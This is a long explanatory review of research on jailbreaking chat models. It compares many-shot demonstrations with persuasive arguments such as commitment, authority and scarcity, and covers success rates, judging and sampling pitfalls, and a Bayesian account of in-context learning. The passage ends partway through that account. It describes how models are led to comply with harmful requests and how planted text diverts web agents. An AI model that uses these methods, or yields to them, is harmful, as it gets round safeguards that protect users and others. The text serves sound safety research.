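# Why demonstrations bypass safety training more reliably than arguments

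## What safety training, demonstrations and arguments are

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests. A model that refuses a request on its own will sometimes answer it when the prompt also includes examples of an assistant complying with similar requests, or an argument for complying that uses reasons, appeals or evidence. Researchers disagree about which works more reliably, and about why examples work at all on a model that has learned to refuse. The answers to both questions depend on how a model comes to refuse.

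### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. It adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of each token that came next in a huge body of text. Nothing in that objective favours refusing. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues a harmful question with whatever its training text makes likely, such as an answer, another question or a complaint about the question.

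Refusals come mostly from safety training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to turn down harmful requests. The same stages also teach it to hold a conversation, follow instructions and do mathematics. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the usual order of these stages: supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

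*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as training on pairs of a prompt and a response, with the same next-token loss as pretraining. When the prompts are harmful requests and the responses are refusals, the model learns to make refusal the likely continuation. Preference optimization uses two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the other. The common version is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scorer rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer can be a second model trained on human preferences or a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether a sum is correct.

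Safety examples can be a small part of post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 data, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mix, supplies 10,957 of the fine-tuning examples, about half a percent.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to be enough for plain requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage of training on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the standard chat version did so 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose after DPO, then fell to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8%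 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% at the end. The model therefore learned nearly all of its refusing in the supervised stage, and the later stages weakened it slightly. Reinforcement learning alone did not make the model safer either. A version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general tasks gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time, more often than the base model. All these rates are based on one response to each request, judged by another model.

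### Role tags and the model's own words

A model receives a whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Role tags, the markers that open and close each message, show which text comes from the system (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), which from the user and which from the assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, point out that the text under each tag differs during training. User text comes from outside and can contain anything, including typos, rude words and harmful requests. Assistant text is usually "on-policy", meaning the kind of text the model itself produces, within the limits its developers set. It is also the text that training optimizes. In ordinary use, assistant text matches the model's own output even more closely, because the model wrote all of it earlier in the chat.

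But the tag is only a label that software outside the model applies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, defines an assistant message as one "sampled from the language model" but notes that developers can send assistant messages that the model never generated. The model has no separate record to check them against. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's context as its record of what it wrote.

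Li and colleagues tested how much a message's role label alone affects the way a model processes text. They placed the same text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message and compared the model's internal activity. In 13 of 25 open models, the activity for the assistant version was clearly different from that for the other two, regardless of who had written the text. The label alone therefore changed how those 13 models processed the passage, but the experiment found no such difference in the other 12. When asked, only seven of the 25 models identified the assistant message as their own.

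A model's own text and inserted text carry the same tag, so a model that can tell them apart must be using something else, possibly the wording. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests eight models by asking them whether someone else inserted part of their earlier text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognize and react to their own generations.

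### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The effect does not carry over to a new conversation. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, illustrate in-context learning with capital cities. One prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, and ends with Egypt. Another replaces the pairs with an instruction to map a country to its capital, and also ends with Egypt. The expected answer to both is Cairo, although the prompts share only their last line.

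Each worked pair in the prompt is a "shot", and "many-shot" means dozens to hundreds of them. Developers don't want to train away the ability to learn from shots because it is very useful (Ackerman and Panickssery mention translation, summarization and arithmetic).

Base models already learn from examples in the prompt, as Davidson and colleagues note, but they need post-training to follow instructions. So some of the influence that examples have on a chat model was there before it was trained to refuse.

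### One request, three kinds of prompt

Suppose developers have trained a model never to insult its user. Researchers like this case because the rule is real but breaking it hurts nobody. A user who wants an insult anyway can try to get one in several ways.

An instruction tells the model what to do, as in "Call me a jerk." An argument adds reasons to comply. The user might say that they are rehearsing for a comedy roast, that they won't be offended, or that a reliable source told them the model is allowed to do it. A demonstration is an example, placed in the prompt, of a request and the response to it, with no reasons given. Here the response is an insult. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) used a version in which the questions were innocent and only the answers were rude, so the prompt showed a pattern of insults without asking for one or defending it.

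*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two approaches on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The bare command got an insult 19% of the time (elsewhere the paper gives 10%). The rate was 72% when the user added that a world-famous AI developer had vouched for the model's help, and 32% when the person vouching knew nothing about AI. Authority may have a large effect, but the rates for the supposedly neutral comparison prompts, used across the study's seven persuasion techniques, ranged from 2% to 90%. Incidental wording evidently matters a great deal, so a result for one argument is weak evidence about arguments as a class.

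Some prompts have features of both arguments and demonstrations. One of the techniques was to tell the model that 92% of other models had complied with the same request. This is still an argument, because it reports compliance without showing any. The model complied 96% of the time, compared with 90% when told that only 8% had complied, so the statistic itself made very little difference. A user might also defend roasts as a form of affection and quote an exchange in which a guest asked a comedian for a jab and got one. The quoted exchange is a demonstration within an argument. If the model then produces an insult, only an experiment that varies the argument and the exchange separately could show which was responsible.

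The model's own earlier reply is harder to classify. Meincke and colleagues had the user ask first for a milder insult, "bozo", which the model supplied, and then for "jerk". Compliance with the second request rose to 100%. They classify this as commitment, people's tendency to act consistently with what they have already done, which is one of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion. But the prompt contains no reason to comply. It contains a request and a compliant response, followed by a similar request, so it is a one-shot demonstration by the definition above. Unlike in most demonstrations, the model wrote the reply itself.

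The classification matters because the precedent is also among the strongest techniques in the larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 126,000 conversations with three newer models that reason before answering, and used requests with more at stake than an insult. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% across all seven techniques, and from 47% to 83% with a precedent. Some of the effect the study attributes to persuasion is therefore arguably due to example, though how much is unclear. In the sample prompts, the precedent is compared with a lone request with no earlier exchange, so the gap also includes any effect of an already friendly conversation. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a ranking of techniques, since so much depends on how each one is worded.

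On paper none of these prompts should work against a firm rule. The October 2025 wording of the *Model Spec* gives assistant messages no authority at all. It tells the model not to let lower-ranking content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles, and it names commands, moral arguments and logical arguments as things to resist. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully live up to the document. (The company revised the *Model Spec* on August 18, 2026; the changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe mostly concern other matters, such as how models should relate to teenagers.)

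### Measuring whether a prompt worked

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge counts at least one of the allowed responses as a harmful answer. The compliance rate is the share of responses that a judge does not classify as refusals.

Measured success rates depend on the judge, sometimes heavily. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight ways of getting round safety training on three open models. For requests translated into languages with little training data, the success rate was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a model judged whether the response was a specific and convincing answer. In many of the supposed successes, the model being tested had only translated the request back into English.

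The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then it fails with probability $1-p$, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, and

$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

With a $p$ = 1% chance of success per attempt, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the prompt is no more effective on any single attempt.

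Nguyen and colleagues caution that some real requests are harder than others, which can change the answer considerably. Suppose that half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 90 attempts now yield a success on about 42% of requests. Even so, the effect of repeated tries is easy to observe. Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, gave no successful answers to 50 plainly worded harmful requests with one try at each. With 100 tries at each and the stricter judge, the attack success rate was 50%. Some of that may be judging error, since picking the best of many responses also picks out the judge's mistakes. A comparison between examples and arguments means little unless both get the same judge and the same number of tries.

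Negative log-likelihood avoids sampling altogether. The researcher fixes a particular response in advance and asks how improbable the model finds it. For a prompt with $n$ demonstrations, each a question $q_i$ with an answer $a_i$, followed by a new question $q^*$ and the fixed answer $a^*$, Anil and colleagues compute

$$\text{NLL} = -\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)$$

and average it over many prompts. Lower means more probable. Nothing ties the measure to demonstrations: put an argument where the examples stood and the same calculation goes through.

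Negative log-likelihood is more informative than attack success rate when successes are rare. Suppose a change to a prompt raises the probability of a particular harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. If you draw 100 responses before the change and 100 after, almost certainly neither batch will contain that answer, so the measured attack success rate stays at zero. The negative log-likelihood, however, falls from 13.8 to 9.2 (in natural logarithms), which reflects the hundredfold increase in probability. This sensitivity let Anil and colleagues trace a smooth curve as they added examples, starting from prompts with very few.

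The number measures how likely a model is to produce one fixed wording. It can miss a model that complies in other words, or one that becomes more likely to begin a harmful answer but not to finish the tested one. Calculating it also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies do not always give. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models for that reason. A fall from 13.8 to 9.2 means the tested answer has become more likely, but a user who sends the prompt once still has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it.

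## Do demonstrations work more reliably than arguments?

One kind of prompt could be more reliable than another in at least four ways: it succeeds more often in the same number of tries, it works on a wider range of requests, its effect grows more predictably as the user adds more of the same material, or it keeps working on newer models after developers have had time to respond. The case for demonstrations is good on predictable growth, partly because the persuasion studies never measured it for arguments, but much weaker on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt on the same three models in 2026 and found that persuasion worked better on all of them.

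### What adding examples does

The case for demonstrations rests largely on work from 2024, when Anil and colleagues filled prompts with up to hundreds of examples. Models had recently begun to accept prompts that long. Some of the tests used requests for help with harmful acts such as deception. Others used yes/no questions from personality tests for traits such as psychopathy, and a third set paired innocent questions with insulting answers.

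On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. On the harmful requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to get the demonstrated answers from all five models in the study (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B). The personality result is less alarming than it sounds, because safety training may do little to prevent a one-word "yes" to a question about one's character, which gives nobody dangerous information.

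Going from nothing at five examples to consistent success at 256 looks like crossing a threshold, but the underlying curve is smooth. Anil and colleagues tracked the negative log-likelihood of fixed harmful answers as they added examples, and found that it follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $C$ sets how high the curve starts, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. $K$ is a floor that the curve approaches but never crosses, however many examples the prompt contains. If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

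$$\log(\text{NLL}) = \log C - \alpha \log n,$$

which is a straight line on a log-log plot, with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$. Every doubling of the number of examples then multiplies the negative log-likelihood by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$.

A smooth curve can look like a threshold. With the made-up values $C = 14$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the tested answer has a probability of about one in 1.2 million after one example. After five examples, the probability is about one in 500, which is more than two thousand times higher, but a researcher who draws a few dozen responses will probably see no change. The probability reaches 17% with 64 examples and 42% with 256.

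The law translates this directly into success rates only when the answer is short. Any exact wording of a long answer is very unlikely even if the model complies every time, so success rates for long answers have to come from sampled responses.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks. In six standard question sets, covering trivia, logic, common sense and other topics, the expected answers became more probable along a power law as examples were added. The effect on harmful requests therefore looks like ordinary in-context learning, and measuring it with a few examples allows a rough forecast of how many an attack would need to succeed. Larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from examples than smaller ones. The effect persisted when the dialogue's format changed and, if the examples were varied enough, when their topic changed. Further safety training shifted the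 start of the curve but did not flatten it.

There is no such curve for arguments, because the persuasion studies did not measure one. They vary which argument a prompt contains and how many prompts the user gets to try. Measuring the curve would require testing prompts with one argument, then two, then four, and recording the same outcome each time. The effect might grow as smoothly as it does with demonstrations, or it might level off as more arguments are added.

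### How far arguments get

The main result for arguments is at least as strong as any that Anil and colleagues reported. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from the social sciences, ranging from logical appeals and expert endorsements to threats, and used a language model to rewrite harmful requests with each one. Within ten trials, the rewrites succeeded for at least 92% of 50 harmful requests on each of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

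A "trial", however, was a run through all 40 techniques that stopped at the first success, so ten trials could mean 400 prompts for a single request. Within three trials, or up to 120 prompts, the success rates were 68% for Llama 2, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4. The judge was strict, counting only the top score on a five-point scale of harmfulness as a success, but with up to 400 prompts per request, it also had more chances to make a mistake.

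For GPT-4, 88% of requests succeeded after 120 prompts and 92% after 400. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, the first figure would imply a chance of about 1.8% per prompt, and 400 prompts would succeed on 99.9% of requests. The actual figure was lower, so either a few requests failed with nearly every prompt, or the later trials mostly repeated what had already failed.

An earlier stage of the same study comes closer to measuring the effect of a single argument. Zeng and colleagues turned 42 requests into 33,600 persuasive prompts, sent them to GPT-3.5, and counted the share that worked. GPT-3.5 refused every request when it was stated plainly. The most effective techniques, logical appeal and the endorsement of an authority, succeeded more than 60% of the time in some categories of harm.

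Zeng and colleagues tried up to 120 persuasive prompts per request on two early Claude models, one of them Claude 2, and none succeeded. The model best known for being vulnerable to demonstrations was therefore not among those most vulnerable to persuasion, so comparing the headline figures is risky.

### When the best argument is an example

The 2025 study of insult and drug requests by Meincke and colleagues is the other main evidence that arguments work. Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The strongest technique was commitment, in which the model sets a precedent by first granting an easier request. In the insult test, this amounts to a one-shot demonstration.

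The drug test used the same technique. GPT-4o mini complied 0.7% of the time when asked directly how to make a regulated drug, but in all 1,000 conversations when it had first answered a question about making vanillin, a flavouring. The table compares each technique with a prompt that lacked it or used a weaker version. The last column shows the average for three newer models, taken from the 2026 follow-up by Meincke and colleagues.

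| Technique | Insult, 2025 | Regulated drug, 2025 | Regulated substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model has granted an easier request) | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Authority (an expert is involved) | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Unity (the user claims a close bond) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
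| Social proof (others do it too) | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done a favour) | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Liking (flattery) | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |

In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) tested appeals to commitment without any earlier reply from the model. They rewrote 520 harmful requests according to the same seven principles and sent each rewrite to six open models as a single message. Commitment ranked fifth or sixth of the seven on every model, measured by how informative the harmful answers were. The models and requests differ from those of Meincke and colleagues, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is what one would expect if the earlier reply mattered more than the appeal to consistency.

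The vanillin answer was harmless, so it may have worked by making the next question look like part of an innocent chemistry lesson rather than by setting an example of breaking a rule. If so, it changed how the model interpreted the request, as a good argument might.

The 2026 study hints that it matters who wrote the earlier answer. In the reciprocity prompts, the user supplied instructions for an easier substance and then asked about the harder one. The model complied 24% or 31% of the time, depending on how much effort the user claimed to have made. In the commitment test, it complied 47% of the time when the request came alone and 83% of the time when it had already given an earlier answer itself. An answer supplied by the user therefore showed no sign of increasing compliance. This is only a hint, because Meincke and colleagues did not design the study to compare these conditions, and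 the prompts' wording differs in other ways.

Commitment, the most effective persuasion technique in both studies, is arguably an example rather than an argument. Without it, the average rises from about 37% to 67% in the 2025 study and from about 34% to 46% in the 2026 study. These effects are about a quarter smaller than those with commitment included, but they are still substantial, so arguments do influence models.

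### Testing both on the same model

Anil and colleagues reported one direct comparison, on Claude 2.0. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing ways around safety training. A prompt with 128 demonstrations succeeded on 31% of the requests. Persuasive prompts like those Zeng and colleagues developed succeeded on none, and the best other method in the comparison succeeded on 2%.

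The persuasion figure came from HarmBench's published results, and Anil and colleagues did not rerun it. They also used GPT-4 as the judge instead of HarmBench's own classifier, though this probably didn't inflate the demonstrations' success rate. The two judges agreed on 91% of 200,000 sample responses, and HarmBench's classifier called the response harmful in 77% of the disagreements. A bigger problem is the choice of model. Zeng and colleagues had also got 0% on Claude 2, while their prompts succeeded on more than nine in ten requests to GPT-4. The comparison shows that demonstrations can work where arguments fail, but it is weak evidence for a general ranking because the model had already resisted persuasion.

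Examples also did not always beat plain text on Claude 2.0. In a test of defences, a prompt with 205 demonstrations succeeded on 61% of deception requests. When Anil and colleagues surrounded that prompt with a short written warning, the rate fell to 2%. Adding demonstrations of refusals lowered it only to 54%. The warning was an instruction that favoured refusing, so the test provides little evidence about arguments for complying.

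The October 2026 comparison by Nguyen and colleagues suggests the opposite. They tested three small open models on 50 harmful requests, using either twenty demonstrations or persuasive rewrites in five styles. The rates below come from the model that judged whether answers were specific and convincing under the rules of the StrongREJECT benchmark.

| Prompt | Responses per request | Llama 2 (7B) | Vicuna (7B) | Qwen3 (8B) |
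|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 1 | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Twenty demonstrations | 1 | 0% | 44% | 2% |
| Persuasion | best of 5 | 22% | 100% | 36% |

Persuasion still does at least as well as demonstrations under two other judges. One counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and gives persuasion 26%, 92% and 68%, against 0%, 40% and 2% for demonstrations. The other, a classifier trained on human preferences, gives much lower rates for both. Persuasion gets 0%, 18% and 2%, and demonstrations get 0%, 4% and 0%, with the tie on Llama 2.

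But persuasion got five responses per request and demonstrations got one. Solved for $p$, the earlier formula for independent attempts turns a success rate $s$ over five attempts into a rate per attempt of

$$p = 1-(1-s)^{1/5}.$$

Persuasion's success rate of 36% over five responses on Qwen3 works out to about 8.5% per response, and its 22% on Llama 2 works out to about 4.8%. Both are still above the demonstration results of 2% and 0%, but with only 50 requests the remaining gaps could be luck. If demonstrations had the same chance of success per response as persuasion, a test of 50 requests would produce no successes on Llama 2 about one time in twelve, and at most one on Qwen3 about one time in fifteen.

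The formula doesn't give a useful estimate for Vicuna, because a 100% success rate within five attempts would imply 100% on each attempt. A much lower rate could have produced the same result. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all 50 requests would succeed within five attempts about one time in five. A 50% rate is close to the 44% that demonstrations achieved with a single response, so the apparent 56-point gap on Vicuna might be almost entirely due to the extra attempts.

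However, this correction probably lowers the rate too much, because some requests are harder than others. If 36% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the four extra attempts would add nothing, and the rate per attempt would be 36%. Qwen3's true rate per attempt is therefore likely between 8.5% and 36%. In the same paper, a fixed fictional framing succeeded against Vicuna on 32% of requests with one response and 66% with five. The extra attempts helped a great deal, but less than they would have if the attempts were independent, which would have given about 85%.

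The same correction weakens other persuasion results. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report success rates of 28% to 72% for persuasive requests and 1% to 21% for plain ones, but they counted a persuasive request as a success if any of its seven versions worked. If the attempts were independent, the 72% on Vicuna would come to about 17% per attempt, compared with 19% for a single plain request. The implied rate is also below the plain one on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. On the other three models, persuasion still does better, at about 5% per attempt against 2% or less for plain requests. These per-attempt figures are roughly lower limits, so persuasion may still have helped on Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, but the reported gap doesn't establish that it did.

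In the 2026 comparison, Llama 2 and Vicuna may also not have received all of the demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues ran both models with a context window of 2,048 tokens, which leaves about 100 tokens for each of the twenty examples before counting the request and the answer. The examples in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts averaged roughly 270 tokens, assuming each prompt held 256 examples. Twenty examples of that length would need more than 5,000 tokens, so the software may have cut off many of them. This probably doesn't explain the 2% on Qwen3, since the limit applied to the other two models.

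Even the full twenty examples are far fewer than the 128 or 256 at which Claude 2.0 gave way, so the comparison tests demonstrations near the low end of the range over which adding examples makes them more effective. The same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers, which might favour persuasion. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance or a general ranking, and they did not repeat the full experiment.

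With equal budgets, neither demonstrations nor arguments have been shown to work more reliably. Twenty examples probably did worse than persuasion on Llama 2 and Qwen3, but 128 examples clearly did better on Claude 2.0. To settle the question, a study would need to test both methods on the same models with the same judge, sample the same number of responses for each prompt, and use a context window long enough to fit the examples.

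### Consistency across requests

An argument that works for one request often fails for another. Zeng and colleagues found that logical appeals were very effective on GPT-3.5 for requests involving the unauthorized practice of law but less effective for political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better. In Meincke and colleagues' 2025 results, the deadline raised compliance by 72 points for the insult request and 29 points for the drug request.

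The best argument also varies by model. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues found that scarcity was the most effective principle on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3, while authority was the most effective on Gemma and Phi-4 and the least effective on Llama 3. A user who doesn't know the model well has to try several arguments, which is presumably why persuasion studies often report the best of many.

Meincke and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiment with three more insults and two more drugs, for 70,000 conversations in all. The average effect of persuasion fell from 39 points to 28. Commitment remained the most dependable technique in every analysis, while the order of the other six varied. If the model's own earlier compliance counts as a demonstration, this is the best evidence that examples work more consistently across requests than arguments do.

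User-supplied examples have produced less consistent results. In the tests by Anil and colleagues, adding more examples helped on harmful requests, personality questions and insults, without a tailored appeal for each. Yet 128 demonstrations failed on 69% of the HarmBench requests, and they worked much less well on some categories of harm than others. Anil and colleagues suspect that the prompts had too few relevant examples for the weak categories, which were also the ones with the fewest requests to draw examples from. Results also varied widely between models in the 2026 comparison, where the same twenty-example method scored 44% on Vicuna and almost nothing on the other two. Demonstrations seem to help fairly consistently, at least when there are enough of them, but how much they help varies with the model and the type of request.

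### Newer models

The evidence on newer models is better for arguments than for demonstrations. In the 2026 follow-up, Meincke and colleagues tested seven techniques on each of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique, significantly in 19. The average gain was 16 points, down from 39 in the 2025 study of GPT-4o mini. Better safety training may explain some of the drop, but the requests, prompts and scoring also changed between the studies.

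The follow-up also left out the requests that matter most, those that a model always refuses. Meincke and colleagues chose six substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because a technique can't show an effect on a request that always gets the same answer. This was a sensible way to detect persuasion, but it can't show whether persuasion works when a model refuses every time. A pilot in the 2025 study suggests that it often doesn't. On GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, 10 of the 49 combinations of technique and request got no compliance with or without persuasion. Meincke and colleagues set these aside, along with 12 in which the model always complied. In the rest, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

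Greater capability doesn't seem to protect a model from either approach. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 complied with persuasive prompts more readily than GPT-3.5, and suggest that a model that understands an argument better may be easier to persuade with it. Larger Claude 2.0 models also took fewer examples to jailbreak than smaller ones. Any increase in resistance since then probably comes from training rather than size.

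Persuasion can also run over many turns. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to jailbreak nine widely used models in long conversations, and concluded that this makes getting round safety training cheap and easy for non-experts. But long conversations mix argument with demonstration, because the target's earlier replies stay in the prompt and each small concession can serve as a precedent for the next request, as it did in the commitment tests.

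In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested web agents, which are models that operate a browser, by planting misleading text in copies of popular websites. The text diverted GPT-5 from its task in 13% of tests and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. Every text combined a persuasion technique with another method, such as repeated examples. The results show that such combinations still work on fairly recent models, but not how much the examples and the argument each contributed.

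The most recent result for plain demonstrations on their own is negative. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) got no harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a small number of examples in ordinary question-and-answer form, although a different kind of prompt that did succeed still needed examples. But five examples did nothing to Claude 2.0 either. Given the 2024 curve, so few examples would be expected to fail whether the model was still vulnerable to hundreds of them or developers had fixed the problem. Finding out which is true would require repeating, on a current model, the experiment with hundreds of examples that Anil and colleagues ran on Claude 2.0.

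## The view that demonstrations accumulate as evidence

Anil and colleagues found that the probability of a harmful answer rises smoothly as a prompt includes more examples of compliance. One explanation is that the model treats each example as evidence about whether it is continuing a text in which the assistant refuses harmful requests or one in which it answers them. One compliant answer makes further compliance slightly more likely, and a hundred can outweigh a strong initial expectation of refusal. On this view, safety training creates that expectation but doesn't stop evidence from counting against it.

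### Inferring the source of a text

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) works out the idea for harmless tasks. One of its prompts states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gives "Polish" the highest probability. Nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from lists like this, so its success needs explaining.

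Their explanation starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography stays with one kind of subject and tends to give facts in a familiar order, so a model that has identified a text as a biography will predict the next sentence better than one that uses only the last few words. Pretraining therefore favours models that infer a hidden property of the whole document, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. Given a prompt full of examples, the same ability picks out the concept that the examples share. For a finite list of concepts,

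$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Examples matter mainly through the last factor. As they accumulate, it concentrates on one concept, and the model's output comes to match that concept.

Such prompts don't resemble the training text, which makes the inference harder. No biography, for instance, jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed. With enough examples, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one, provided that each example carries more information favouring the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples can obscure. Longer examples help because they carry more information per join.

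"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests its theory on small models trained on GINC, an artificial language generated by five concepts. The models became more accurate when given more examples, up to 64, and longer ones. Models did not learn from examples when their pretraining text contained only one concept or moved between symbols at random.

They also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining. This result bears most directly on safety training, because it implies that examples select a behaviour the model has already learned rather than teach it a new one. A compliant example would then work on a chat model because pretraining included plenty of text in which people answer harmful requests.

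The theory fits less well with the finding that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. An ideal reasoner weighing independent pieces of evidence would reach the same conclusion in any order.

For chat models, researchers often describe the hidden property as a speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an assistant message that insults the user is evidence that some other character is speaking. In its announcement of the persona selection model, Anthropic says it is confident that persona selection is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how much it leaves out.

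### Adding up the evidence

Let $c$ be the hypothesis that the speaker complies with harmful requests, $c'$ the hypothesis that it does not, and $x$ the examples in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{log posterior odds} = \text{log prior odds} + \text{log likelihood ratio}.$$

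The prior odds describe how likely compliance was before any examples. The likelihood ratio measures how much better $c$ predicts the examples than $c'$ does. If the examples are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, their likelihood ratios multiply, so each one adds its own amount to the log odds. The probability of $c$ is then

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log odds}}},$$

an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. At log odds of −9, adding 1 raises the probability only from 0.012% to 0.034%, but at log odds of 0 the same addition raises it from 50% to 73%. Like the power law, a steady accumulation of evidence can therefore look like a threshold.

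*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formula that can be fitted to real models. If every example matches $c$ equally well, the evidence should grow in proportion to $N$, the number of examples. Experiments suggest slower growth, so the paper multiplies the evidence by a discount proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, which leaves $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly additional examples lose value. The discount is based on the observed power law, not derived from Bayes' rule, so the formula doesn't explain why later examples matter less.

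They also steered the models, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To find the direction, they took the average activations for answers that match a persona and subtracted the average for answers that don't. (Researchers have found a refusal direction in a similar way.) If the model represents the persona along a straight line, adding $m$ copies of the direction should raise the log odds by $a \cdot m$, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a shift in the prior. Their full model is

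$$\text{log odds} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the log prior odds without steering.

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the examples answered yes or no as one of five personas would: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist, or someone who believes life has no meaning. The prompts contained 0 to 128 examples. At each of 25 lengths, the researchers averaged the probability of the answer that matched the persona over 100 random sequences of examples.

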